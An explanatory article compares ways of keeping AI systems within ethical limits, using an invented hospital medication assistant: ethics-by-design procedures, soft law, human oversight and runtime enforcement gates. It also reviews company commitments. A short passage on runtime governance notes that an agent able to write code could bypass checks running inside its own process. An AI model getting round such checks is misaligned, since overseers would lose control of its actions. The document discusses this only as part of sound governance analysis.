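# Ethics by design, voluntary rules and human oversight of AI, and the case for technically enforced constraints

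## Four ways of keeping an AI system within ethical limits

AI ethics is the study of what AI systems should and should not do, and of how the people who build and run them can make them behave that way. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many lists of principles. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites a review by Jobin and colleagues that found 84 of them. A list of principles does not specify who has to do what to make a particular system follow it.

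There are four common ways to keep an AI system within ethical limits. In ethics by design, developers follow a procedure that brings ethical requirements into every stage of building the system. Under soft law, companies sign guidelines and commitments that no court enforces. With human oversight, staff watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. With a technically enforced constraint, engineers build in a limit that stops a forbidden action whether or not anyone is watching. Critics of soft law most often want a fifth approach, hard law, which consists of binding rules backed by courts, regulators and penalties.

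### An invented hospital system

The differences are easier to see in a single case. Suppose that a hospital runs a medication assistant, a program that uses a large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text and generates text in reply). The assistant reads patients' records, answers their questions about their medicines and drafts medication orders for the pharmacy. The hospital sets four requirements:

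- R1: the assistant issues no dose above the permitted maximum.
- R2: the assistant tells patients that they are dealing with an AI.
- R3: a clinician makes the final treatment decision.
- R4: the assistant treats no patient group worse than another.

R1 closely resembles a rule that *Provable AI Ethics and Explainability in Medical and Educational AI Agents* (Thurzo, 2025) says a medical system should have at its core: "Treatment recommendations must never exceed maximum safe dosage limits."

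The four requirements are of quite different kinds. R1 concerns a number in an order, and R2 concerns a sentence on a screen. R3 applies to the staff as much as to the software, so a clinician who clicks "approve" without reading has violated it even though the log shows an approval. Checking R4 requires comparing many patients, because unequal treatment isn't visible in a single order.

### What each means consists of

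Ethics by design is a procedure by which developers turn ethical values into requirements and tasks at each stage of building a system. For the medication assistant, developers turn the value "avoid harm" into requirement R1, and R1 into tasks: find an authoritative table of maximum doses, decide where in the program to check doses against it, and test the finished assistant with cases that could lead it to exceed the limit.

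Soft law covers guidelines, codes and voluntary commitments that no court or regulator can enforce directly. In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Thomas Burri describes it as not technically binding, but shows that it can gain an authority close to that of binding rules. Lawyers can also use it to interpret binding rules that are ambiguous, and the European Commission incorporated ethical norms on AI into its 2021 proposal for a regulation.

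Soft law can add to legislation as well as serve as a weaker substitute for it. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, draw on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of "soft ethics", which concerns what people ought to do beyond what the law requires. A hospital could comply with every discrimination statute while its AI assistant gave vaguer answers to patients who write in a second language. A voluntary code might cover that.

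Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, supervise, correct or stop an AI system. The checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, separates the technical requirements from the organisational ones. The technical requirement is that people can pause, override or reverse automated decisions. The organisational requirements are a policy on which sensitive decisions need human judgment, clear responsibilities within the workflow, and active review of what the system produces. A hospital that can stop a system but has not assigned anyone to do so meets only the technical requirement. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports a similar division, in which effective oversight depends on the system's design, the individual overseer and the circumstances in which that person works.

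A technically enforced constraint is a limit built into software or hardware that blocks or changes a forbidden action without anyone deciding to comply at that moment. One way to build it is runtime enforcement, which checks a system's actions against rules while it runs and stops or alters those that break them. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, define the enforcer as a component that observes a system's execution and modifies its behaviour to comply with a specification. An enforcer differs from a monitor, which only observes. In the hospital, engineers could place a gate between the assistant and the pharmacy, through which every order must pass. The gate looks up the maximum dose for the drug and the patient and blocks any order that exceeds it.

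Not every software safeguard counts as technical enforcement. An engineer might write "never exceed the maximum dose" into the system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before a conversation starts. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that this is not enforcement, because the instruction makes the forbidden action less likely but nothing blocks the action if the model generates it anyway. Removing a permission does block it, since an agent without access to email cannot send one, whatever its instructions. They also don't count checks that run inside the agent's own process as governance, because an agent that can write code could in principle use it to bypass them. (Kaptein and Khan both list a company, Kyvvu, as an affiliation.) By this standard, the pharmacy gate counts only if it sits outside the assistant and the assistant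 has no other way to place an order.

The means overlap in practice, since a statute can require a gate and a gate can pass doubtful orders to a doctor. They differ in whose action R1 depends on.

| Means | Who must act for R1 to hold | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics by design | Developers, who write the dose requirement, build for it and test it; managers, who give them the time | During development and at every later change |
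| Soft law | The supplier and the hospital, which choose to honour a guideline on safe dosing | Whenever the guideline applies |
| Hard law | The supplier and the hospital, which obey; a regulator or court, which finds and punishes breaches | Whenever the law applies, and after a breach |
| Human oversight | The clinician or pharmacist, who notices the excessive dose and stops the order | At every order |
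| Technically enforced constraint | Pharmacists, who set the maximum; engineers, who route every order through the gate | Before use and whenever a maximum changes; nobody at the moment of the order |

People still have to choose the maximum and keep it current, but the constraint removes the need for a person to do the right thing each time an order comes through.

### Two meanings of "ethics by design"

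Writers on AI have used the phrase "ethics by design" to mean either a procedure that developers follow or a set of ethical decision routines inside the machine. The critique of ethics by design makes little sense unless these two meanings are kept separate.

The machine meaning is prominent in the earlier literature. In *Ethics by Design*, Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues (2018) applied the term to methods that let autonomous agents reason about the ethics of their decisions, and to tools that guarantee that an agent's behaviour stays within given moral bounds. They contrasted this with regulation through legislation and standards. On their account, the AI system is itself the ethical agent. If a system cannot reason morally, a human supervisor with enough information to judge when to intervene could watch it, or its surroundings could make deviation impossible, as on a smart highway where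 the road infrastructure controls the vehicles. The pharmacy gate is closer to the smart highway than to a machine that reasons about ethics.

Virginia Dignum, that paper's lead author, also distinguished ethics by, in and for design. According to Hagendorff's *AI virtues* (2020), ethics by design puts ethical decision routines into AI systems, ethics in design supplies development methods that help people evaluate a system's ethical implications, and ethics for design secures the integrity of developers. By these definitions, the developers' procedure would fall mainly under ethics in design. But guidance for research funded by the European Union adopted "ethics by design" as the name of the procedure, and the term has that meaning from here on.

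*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicitly and explicitly ethical systems. An implicitly ethical system makes acceptable choices because of how its designers specified it, without considering right and wrong as it runs, whereas an explicitly ethical system does consider them. A gate that compares a dose with a limit is implicitly ethical, because the pharmacists did the moral thinking when they set the limit. An assistant that weighed a dying patient's pain against the danger of a large dose would be explicitly ethical, and its developers or the hospital would still have to show that it reasons acceptably.

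Critics who complain that ethics by design depends on the goodwill of developers are talking about the procedure. They can still accept ethical limits built into the machine, and some of them call for such limits.

### The argument against relying on people

The critique is usually made in a sentence or two. Set out in full, it needs more steps than that:

1. Under ethics by design, soft law and human oversight, a norm holds only if certain people do what it requires each time it applies. (Mostly a matter of definition.)
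2. Those people often lack the incentive, skill, time or attention to do it. (Empirical.)
3. So the norm often fails. (Follows from 1 and 2.)
4. A technically enforced constraint needs no such act at the moment when the norm applies. (A matter of definition.)
5. Such a constraint fails less often, for reasons of its own, than people do. (Empirical, and often left unstated.)
6. So a technically enforced constraint would hold better. (Follows from 3, 4 and 5.)

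The opening premise needs qualifying. Carrying out ethics by design depends on human compliance, meaning that people choose to do what a norm requires each time it applies, but what the developers build may not depend on it. For example, developers who follow the procedure may well decide to build the pharmacy gate, and once it is in place, R1 no longer depends on their daily diligence.

The claim about incentive, skill, time and attention combines four claims that concern different people. Incentive is mostly a matter for companies. Hagendorff holds that AI ethics principles lack any mechanism to reinforce them, so departing from a code has little or no consequence, and economic pressure can override good intentions. He also repeats the charge of ethics washing, the use of ethical language or programmes to look responsible or avert regulation without changing conduct. *The User-first Approach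 to AI Ethics* expresses the same doubt more mildly, asking what would motivate organisations with commercial interests to implement a voluntary framework. Skill and time are chiefly problems for developers. An engineer may know how to test for a crash but not for unequal treatment, or may know how to test for both but lack the time before a release.

Human reviewers struggle to stay attentive. Thurzo lists fatigue, distraction and the volume of decisions among the weaknesses of human ethical review. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Trust and Transparency in AI* notes that this can happen even when other information contradicts the output. Reviewers can lack attention without lacking incentive or skill. For example, a hospital that fears lawsuits and employs excellent pharmacists may still have a night shift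 too tired to catch a misplaced decimal point.

Human oversight depends on the reviewer catching the error each time. Suppose an AI assistant drafts 100 excessive doses in a year, and a pharmacist has a 99 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that she catches all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so even a reviewer this good will probably miss at least one. A technical gate set to the right maximum dose, on the only route to the pharmacy, would stop all 100.

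But the gate may have the wrong maximum dose, which is why the argument needs its fifth step. A nurse may also bypass the gate by phoning in the order, or the gate may stop a dose that a specialist has good reason to give. Thurzo, who wants such constraints, concedes that they are only as robust as the rules written into them and that a faulty specification can lead a system to certify a harmful decision. A wrong entry in the gate's table affects every order for that drug until somebody corrects it, whereas a tired pharmacist misses occasional orders. Comparing constraints with human review means counting missed violations (forbidden actions that a constraint or a reviewer lets through) and false blocks (permitted actions that a constraint stops) for both, and weighing the harm of each.

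People who agree on the problem propose different remedies. Advocates of hard law want to change incentives by making breaches expensive. Hagendorff wants organisations to cultivate virtues such as honesty and care in the people who build AI, so that they act well even without a rule to follow. Both approaches rely on people to uphold ethical norms and try to make them do so more reliably. Kaptein and colleagues would put a separate layer of software in charge, with human approval as one of the steps it can require. Even Thurzo's proposal, a conceptual design that he has not tested, sends uncertain cases to a clinician and creates the post of Ethical AI Officer to audit the system.

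The argument fails entirely for R3, which requires a considered decision by a clinician. A gate can hold every order until a clinician approves it, but it cannot make the clinician think about the patient, and no constraint could replace that thought. A constraint can enforce R1 without a human act, but the limit then also applies in cases where it is mistaken. This is one reason some lawyers call for legal protection by design, which means building systems so that people keep their legal rights, including the right to contest what the system does.

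## Carrying out ethics by design

The most developed procedure for ethics by design is in Dainow and Brey (2021), *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, written at the request of the European Commission. It builds on two EU-funded projects on the ethics and human rights of AI, SHERPA and SIENNA. SHERPA produced the first version of the procedure and SIENNA improved it. SIENNA (2021) lists the improved version among its proposals, along with guidance on research ethics and on education for industry. The procedure is meant for researchers who seek or hold grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. They must meet the programme's ethics standards for AI, but they don't have to use this procedure. According to its disclaimer, the document is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations. It is version 1.0, and its section on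 privacy still contains what look like two reviewer's comments.

The procedure starts from six values: respect for human agency; privacy and data governance; fairness; individual, social and environmental well-being; transparency; and accountability and oversight. A development team works from these values to a finished system in five steps:

1. Assessment: the team compares the system's purpose with the six values and reconsiders the purpose if it violates one.
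2. Instantiation: the team turns each value into characteristics that this particular system should have. These are its ethical requirements.
3. Mapping: the team turns each requirement into something concrete, such as a function, a data structure or an office procedure.
4. Application: the team decides where in its usual way of working each of these belongs.
5. Implementation: the team does the work while it builds the system.

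The premise is that engineers know how to follow a method for making software reliable or secure, but most have no training in ethical analysis. Giving them a list of tasks should therefore achieve more than asking them to deliberate about ethics.

Teams organise their work in different ways, so Dainow and Brey describe a generic project with six phases and assign 63 tasks to them. A team matches its own stages to these phases, which it can repeat or reorder, and adopts the tasks. Two thirds of the tasks fall in the two design phases, and only two tasks fall in the phase where the team decides what the system is for.

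### Following R2 from value to user test

R2 requires the assistant to tell patients that they are dealing with an AI. It is almost identical to a requirement that Dainow and Brey place under transparency. The table shows how R2 is applied in each of the six phases. The hospital details are invented.

| Phase and number of tasks | Work on R2 | Who must act | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification of objectives (2) | Check that the assistant's purpose does not depend on patients taking it for a nurse | The development team, an AI ethicist if available, and patients whom the team consults | The team carefully builds a product that deceives people |
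| Specification of requirements (5) | Write R2 into the plan and name the person responsible for it | The project lead, and the managers who set the budget | R2 has no owner and no money |
| High-level design (21) | Plan a notice, and look for any feature that a patient could mistake for a human | Designers | The screen has a notice and, next to it, a photograph of a smiling nurse |
| Data collection and preparation (6) | No task specific to R2, but the team could remove sample replies in which staff introduce themselves | Data staff | The assistant copies the replies and gives itself a nurse's name |
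| Detailed design and development (21) | Build the notice, or a form that patients accept before they start | Developers | Patients see nothing |
| Testing and evaluation (8) | Test whether patients understand that no human is answering | Testers, patients, and someone who can stop the release | The hospital finds out from a complaint |

The notice alone may not satisfy R2. Dainow and Brey point out that people who don't know the word "chatbot" can mistake a chatbot for a person even when it carries that label. The procedure therefore includes a user test as well as a component. Suppose 20 patients try the hospital's assistant and, when asked afterwards who answered their questions, six say a nurse. R2 has failed for those six, even though the notice appeared on every screen. The team should then treat the result as seriously as a bug and keep working, because a system that misses its ethical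 requirements does not count as successfully completed. But Dainow and Brey set no pass mark, so the hospital decides whether six in 20 is too many. Under this procedure, it faces no penalty if it releases the assistant anyway.

Much therefore depends on whether anyone inside the organisation can stop a release. Dainow and Brey write in a footnote that ethics by design needs "ethical governance", meaning named people, clear mechanisms and the authority to enforce decisions. This could be part of a senior developer's job in a small organisation, or a whole department in a large one, with a representative on the board and compliance officers in the developer teams. In the main text, however, they only recommend a governance model, so a team can complete the rest of the procedure without anyone having that authority.

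The other three requirements have counterparts too. For R3, Dainow and Brey rule out AI systems that make decisions about a person's health unless people oversee them and those affected can seek redress. For R4, developers should assume that any data about people is biased, skewed or incomplete until they have shown otherwise. They should also check the algorithm itself for bias, for example by counterfactual evaluation, which means changing only a patient's group and seeing whether the answer changes.

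R1 falls under the high-level design task of finding out whether the system could physically harm anyone and including features that reduce the risk. Dainow and Brey give the example of a voice-controlled system, which needs a spoken emergency stop. A team that takes this task seriously has good reason to build the pharmacy gate, but a team could also mark the task complete after writing "never exceed the maximum dose" into the system prompt.

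### Concessions and replies

The two authors claim only that considering a value during design makes the finished system more likely to respect it. They do not claim that the procedure guarantees ethical systems, since later users can always use a system in ways that defeat its design. They also let each organisation decide how to carry out a task and what a value means for its product. Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, acknowledges that this flexibility can help innovation but argues that it also invites inconsistent application and ethics washing. The two teams that answered R1 differently are an example of inconsistent application, and both could honestly report that they had followed the procedure.

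The authors have also answered three objections. One is that they chose the values in advance. They reply that international bodies broadly agree on these six, that many of them reflect established human rights, and that a team can add or drop values. This is fair, but they have worked out requirements and tasks only for these six, so a team that adds a seventh has to work out its own. International bodies also agree mostly on the names of the values. Two hospitals can both endorse fairness but disagree about whether R4 requires equally accurate answers for every group or extra help for patients who understand less.

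The standard IEEE 7000, also published as ISO/IEEE 24748-7000, derives values differently. AI4People Institute's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* describes the method behind it, value-based engineering. Engineers ask the people whom a system will affect what matters to them, and use moral frameworks, especially virtue ethics, to draw out their concerns. Together with existing legal principles, these concerns become "ethical value requirements", which the engineers translate into system requirements. This translation closely resembles the Dainow and Brey procedure, but the values come from the project rather than from a fixed list, and the standard covers software systems in general, not only AI. For the medication assistant, patients might say that they care more about being able to reach a human, which R2 does not guarantee, than about a notice. Dainow and Brey's team would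 also consult patients, but would start with the six values.

IEEE 7000 doesn't solve the compliance problem either. Gao, Lin and Hu (2026), in *Governing brain-computer interfaces as embodied autonomous neural systems*, class it as non-binding guidance for the design phase. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, places the IEEE 7000 series among instruments that often lack enforceable controls spanning the whole development process.

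Another objection is that a list of tasks leaves too little room for reflection. In response, the authors distinguish routine issues, such as privacy or biased data, from special ones specific to a project. They think routine issues need a good method but not much thought, while an ethicist working with the developers should look for the special ones early on. That works only if someone recognises a special issue. R2 looks routine, but a patient with dementia may read the notice, understand it and ten minutes later believe that she is talking to her daughter. No task on the list covers this case, and the guidance only recommends involving an ethicist "if available".

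The last objection is that the procedure is too much work. A team has to read some 30 pages, fit the phases to its own methods and carry out dozens of tasks. The authors reply that nobody can deal with ethics seriously in a few hours, that the skills carry over to the next project, and that half a per cent of a project lasting several person-years could already amount to weeks or months. This last estimate is too high. With 220 working days in a year, half a per cent of five person-years is five and a half days, or about 40 minutes for each of the 63 tasks. That would not cover one round of interviews with patients, let alone an audit of the data. Half a per cent would amount to a month only in a project of more than 15 person-years. The procedure may well be worth the effort, but it takes considerably more effort than this reply implies, and the managers who would have to approve it may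 know that.

### Moraes's five limits

Moraes, a legal scholar, offers five arguments that ethics by design cannot give people effective legal protection. They address the approach in general, and some are much stronger than others when applied to the 2021 guidance.

Moraes first criticizes the weak link to fundamental rights. Privacy is both an ethical value and a legal right, but he says "accountability" and "technical robustness" have no clear counterpart among rights. Dainow and Brey do base their six principles on the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, and they require compliance with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, where personal data is concerned. But they do not go through the Charter article by article. Moraes begins to do this himself for the seven principles of an earlier EU expert group, and he finds articles for accountability and robustness, which weakens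 his own point. His draft does support the point for R2, because the rights he lists next to transparency are freedom of expression and information and access to documents, and neither is plainly a right to know that one is talking to software.

Moraes also objects that ethics consists of rival theories. A utilitarian, who judges by total benefit, might accept a biased system that harms a minority if everyone else gains enough. The objection has little force against the 2021 guidance, which does not ask developers to pick a theory. It flatly requires that the system not negatively affect the interests of relevant groups, and a utilitarian developer has to meet that requirement too. Lawyers also disagree about theory, and Moraes draws on several competing philosophers of law, but courts still reach decisions because they have the authority to settle a case. The difference between law and ethics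 here is therefore who decides, which Moraes treats separately.

He shares Hagendorff's complaint that breaches of ethical norms rarely have consequences, and he is largely right. Dainow and Brey acknowledge that their approach is not mandatory, though it can be partly enforced in two ways. People with the authority described in the footnote could enforce the requirements inside an organisation, although they would be policing their own employer. A research funder also has some power over applicants, because when a team claims that it cannot technically meet a requirement, the funder considers how important that requirement is in deciding whether to grant approval. No funder has this power when a hospital buys its assistant from a company without EU money.

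Moraes uses "lack of closure" to mean that ethical disputes have no authoritative end. Anyone may contest an ethical or legal judgment, but a court can finally settle the legal dispute. Dainow and Brey provide for complaints, traceable records of decisions, and independent audits. They also want organisations to consider how to assess complaints and reply to the people who made them. An ethics committee or a manager can end an argument within the development team, so closure is possible for the developers. A patient who thinks the assistant misled her can complain to the hospital and may get an answer, but the procedure offers her no further recourse if she rejects it.

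His remaining point is that ethics has no procedure for balancing values that conflict. Lawyers have the proportionality test, under which a limit on a right must serve a legitimate aim, be necessary for it and go no further than the aim justifies. Under R4, the hospital needs to know which patients belong to an ethnic group to find out whether the assistant treats that group worse, but data minimisation requires the hospital to collect as little data as it can. Dainow and Brey say that developers should never use data minimisation to hide bias, and should deal with bias without harming privacy rights. This asks the team to satisfy both values, but doesn't help when the team can't. Elsewhere the guidance ranks requirements by what is at stake, so a system that approves loans must be able to explain each decision, while one that manages appointments needs less transparency. The guidance therefore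 has some specific rules for balancing, but no general method.

Moraes illustrates the argument with an invented system that helps a public authority decide who may receive social benefits. He bases the example on the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which the tax authority's software treated nationality and dual citizenship as signs of possible fraud. The authority wrongly reclaimed benefits from tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned in January 2021. In his account, ethics by design would have encouraged careful data selection, internal tests for discrimination and training for caseworkers, but it would not have determined who decides between speed and fairness or given families a way to challenge the outcome.

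The 2021 guidance would have affected the design more than Moraes allows. One of its data tasks is to verify that the data contains no prejudiced assumptions about people of a given national origin, and a team that did this could hardly have kept nationality as a warning sign. But the tax authority would not have been required to carry out the task, and Moraes's point about the families still holds. He concludes that ethics by design can help developers recognise relevant principles, but that legal protection by design, with its binding safeguards and ways to contest a decision, must remain central.

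Gao and colleagues, who write about headsets that read schoolchildren's brain signals, make the same complaint about enforcement and add two others. They say ethics by design covers only the design phase, but the third part of the 2021 guidance deals with buying, deploying and monitoring a system. They also say it ignores differences between sectors, so that fairness means the same for a classroom device as for a loan algorithm. This is true of the guidance, and Dainow and Brey intended it, because they wanted requirements that fit any AI system. A hospital would have to supply the medical content itself, including the maximum doses.

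### Ethics staff inside companies

A procedure that relies on people works only as well as their employers allow. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) draws on interviews with 26 people in 19 organisations who do this work, which companies usually call responsible AI. It reports that companies mostly acted after a problem had surfaced, had few ways to measure ethics work, and left it unclear who was accountable. One of its recommendations is that people at several levels of an organisation should be able to veto a system. This is close to the authority in Dainow and Brey's footnote, and the interviews suggest that few of these organisations gave people such authority.

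*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) studied "ethics entrepreneurs", employees who push for ethics within technology companies. It found that companies left ethics to individuals rather than to a process, so the results depended on who happened to take it up. These employees also bore the risk, since time spent on ethics could count against them where evaluation and promotion followed metrics. One man who had started the ethics initiatives at his former company described the pressure of having to decide, or at least of being the one to bring teams the bad news. Some participants hesitated to let the researchers record or quote them.

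In the hospital's case, this person is the tester who reports, a week before launch, that six of 20 patients thought they were talking to a nurse. The procedure requires her to report this but does not protect her when she does. If she keeps quiet, nobody else may ever find out that R2 failed.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports that many practitioners now have responsible AI as an official part of their jobs, whereas earlier efforts often came from self-motivated individuals. It also cites a large body of research in which leaders push back against people who argue for more responsible technology, and fast, profit-driven work discourages them. Making the work an official duty means it depends less on who happens to care about it, but doesn't give practitioners more time before a release or a boss who welcomes delay.

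Obstacles differ from value to value. *Responsible AI in the Software Industry* reports on interviews with 25 software practitioners, who often worked on fairness, inclusiveness and reliability but gave less attention to transparency and accountability. If this pattern holds generally, R2 is more likely to be neglected than R4, even though R2 is far easier to build.

But R4 also has problems. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), researchers asked practitioners about representational harms, which arise when a system demeans or stereotypes a social group. Several participants saw little incentive to measure these compared with other harms, such as a service working worse for some users. Some built new tests because they had no time to look for existing ones. A hospital team under the same pressure might check whether the assistant gives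 the right dose for every group, but not whether its answers are condescending to older patients.

Some obstacles come from how companies divide the work. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, identifies four common barriers in the literature: the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, organisational culture, and modularity, where different people build separate parts as if along a supply chain. The medication assistant would be a typical product of such a chain. One company trains the language model, another turns it into a medical product, and the hospital connects it to the pharmacy. Each can reasonably assume that one of the others has dealt with R2. Dainow and Brey try to prevent this by making an organisation responsible for the ethical state of any AI system it uses, whoever built it, and by telling buyers to ask suppliers for their documentation. *Strategies for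 Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) adds two more obstacles from earlier research: principles too vague to put into practice, and academic tools that do not match what practitioners need. The 63 tasks are a serious answer to the vagueness, though they can't do much about a company's promotion system.

### Missing evidence about finished systems

The best overview of this research is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, in which Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. They found that awareness of responsible AI has grown, work on it has become more routine, and companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines. However, practitioners still lack training and organisational support, and the tools often do not suit their product or field. About 80 per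 cent of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included participants from Asia, so the findings mostly reflect Western practice.

The methods matter more than these findings to someone deciding whether to adopt ethics by design. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Interviews can help explain why a tester keeps quiet, but they can't establish whether the assistant she worked on treats patients better than it otherwise would have. Deng and colleagues also excluded papers that evaluate a tool or an algorithm without studying practitioners, so their review may have left out tests of finished systems.

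No study appears to have compared systems built with the Dainow and Brey procedure with systems built without it. The 2021 guidance contains no trial results, and Moraes argues from a hypothetical case. The central claim, that considering values during design makes a system more likely to respect them, is therefore plausible but untested, and the charge that the procedure changes nothing is also untested. A first comparison for R2 would not be hard. Several teams could build an assistant from the same brief, with half of the teams carrying out the 63 tasks, and researchers could then ask patients who they thought had answered them.

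Catapang has at least planned a test of a stricter form of ethics by design. He would place gates in the development process, so that a system cannot move to the next stage until it meets set thresholds for performance and safety, legal and procedural compliance, and carbon and water use. Unlike the pharmacy gate, which holds back an order, these gates hold back a release. He has fixed the criteria for success in advance so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results, but he has no results yet. Such a gate would stop the hospital's team from releasing the assistant while six of 20 patients mistook it for a nurse, but only if the threshold allowed fewer than six such mistakes, someone had asked the patients, and nobody could switch the gate off before launch.

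## Relying on guidelines, voluntary commitments and law

The Dainow and Brey procedure is voluntary, so it counts as soft law as well as a method for developers. According to Tech Monitor, a team at Arizona State University collected 634 soft law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019, about 90 per cent of them from 2017 or later. The count does not measure how many of the programmes organisations followed.

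Gutierrez and Marchant, in *How soft law is used in AI governance*, hope that their soft law database will suggest ways to make soft law more effective and credible. In *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, Gutierrez (2021) reports that the weakness critics cite most is soft law's reliance on aligned incentives, because an organisation has to believe that following the norm is in its own interest. A hospital that buys a medication assistant therefore needs to know why the supplier would keep a promise that no court enforces.

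### How a norm can work without a sanction

Reputation is the most obvious answer. A company that publishes a promise gives journalists, customers and its own staff a standard to judge it by. If the supplier has publicly promised R2, a news story about patients who mistook the assistant for a nurse will damage its reputation more than if it had made no promise. This only works if somebody finds out and the supplier's customers care.

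Guidelines are more dependable when buyers write them into purchase contracts. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) presents soft law as a way to promote responsible buying of AI systems. For example, a guideline on safe dosing binds nobody by itself, but a hospital can copy it into its contract with a supplier and withhold payment or sue if the supplier ignores it, although the guideline still doesn't bind anyone outside the contract.

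Professional norms work through training and the opinion of colleagues. A pharmacist may refuse to release a dangerous order without thinking of any statute, because she learned that pharmacists don't release such orders and would be ashamed to explain to another pharmacist why she had.

A norm can also become law later, when legislators who have to regulate an unfamiliar technology borrow from guidelines that companies have already tried. According to BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, soft law is found mostly where binding law is missing or underdeveloped. One example it gives is the AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024.

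Four questions help to show how far a particular commitment binds the organisation that made it:

1. Is it specific enough for someone to point to an act that breaks it?
2. Can people outside the organisation check whether it keeps its word?
3. Can the organisation change the commitment alone?
4. What does a breach cost?

Suppose the supplier's website says the company is "committed to safe dosing". No single order could clearly break that promise, the hospital can't check it, and the supplier can delete it tomorrow without penalty. Now suppose the supplier agrees that the assistant will send no order above the limits in the hospital's own table. Under the agreement, the supplier must give the hospital the logs every month and pay 50,000 euros for each order above the limits, and it can't change these terms without the hospital's signature. Both promises concern R1, but only the second gives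 the hospital much to rely on.

### Tests of a professional code and of company promises

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on the code that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version. Everyone then responded to 11 situations by choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure".

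The code made no statistically significant difference for students or professionals in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars carried software that recognised an official test and kept pollution within the limits only during the test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

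The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval from these counts runs from a 13-point fall in the share willing to write the software to a 24-point rise. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. It also measured only what people said they would do. McNamara and his co-authors cite six earlier studies, in other fields, that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

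None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the software. The researchers suggest that well-known scandals may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. That is possible, but they did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI product safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each company had itself published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole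 team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, and Apple, which signed last, scored lowest, with 13.3 per cent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which is consistent with the lack of authority that ethics staff describe in interviews.

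The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the files that hold a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average for this commitment is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results, apparently because the team scored the data company Palantir at zero in one place and at 100 per cent in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

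These figures measure what companies disclose. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing about it, and only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. The figures also don't measure the effect of signing, because a company can score well for things it would have done anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the next eight 44.6 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the early signatories' business.

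Much of the difficulty came from vague wording. For example, the companies committed to "protecting children" without saying what would count. Meta earned that point for working with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Salesforce said it rewarded outsiders who find security flaws, but it got no point because it did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. The White House had set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and allow public verification.

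### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy tied the safeguards required to a model's capabilities. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities grew faster than the company's ability to comply with its safety procedures.

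Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect since 24 February, no longer contains that general pledge. The company now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will wait until it matches them. Version 3.0 contains no promise to delay when Anthropic is in a close race with a competitor that has not contained the risk, which is when commercial pressure to continue would be greatest.

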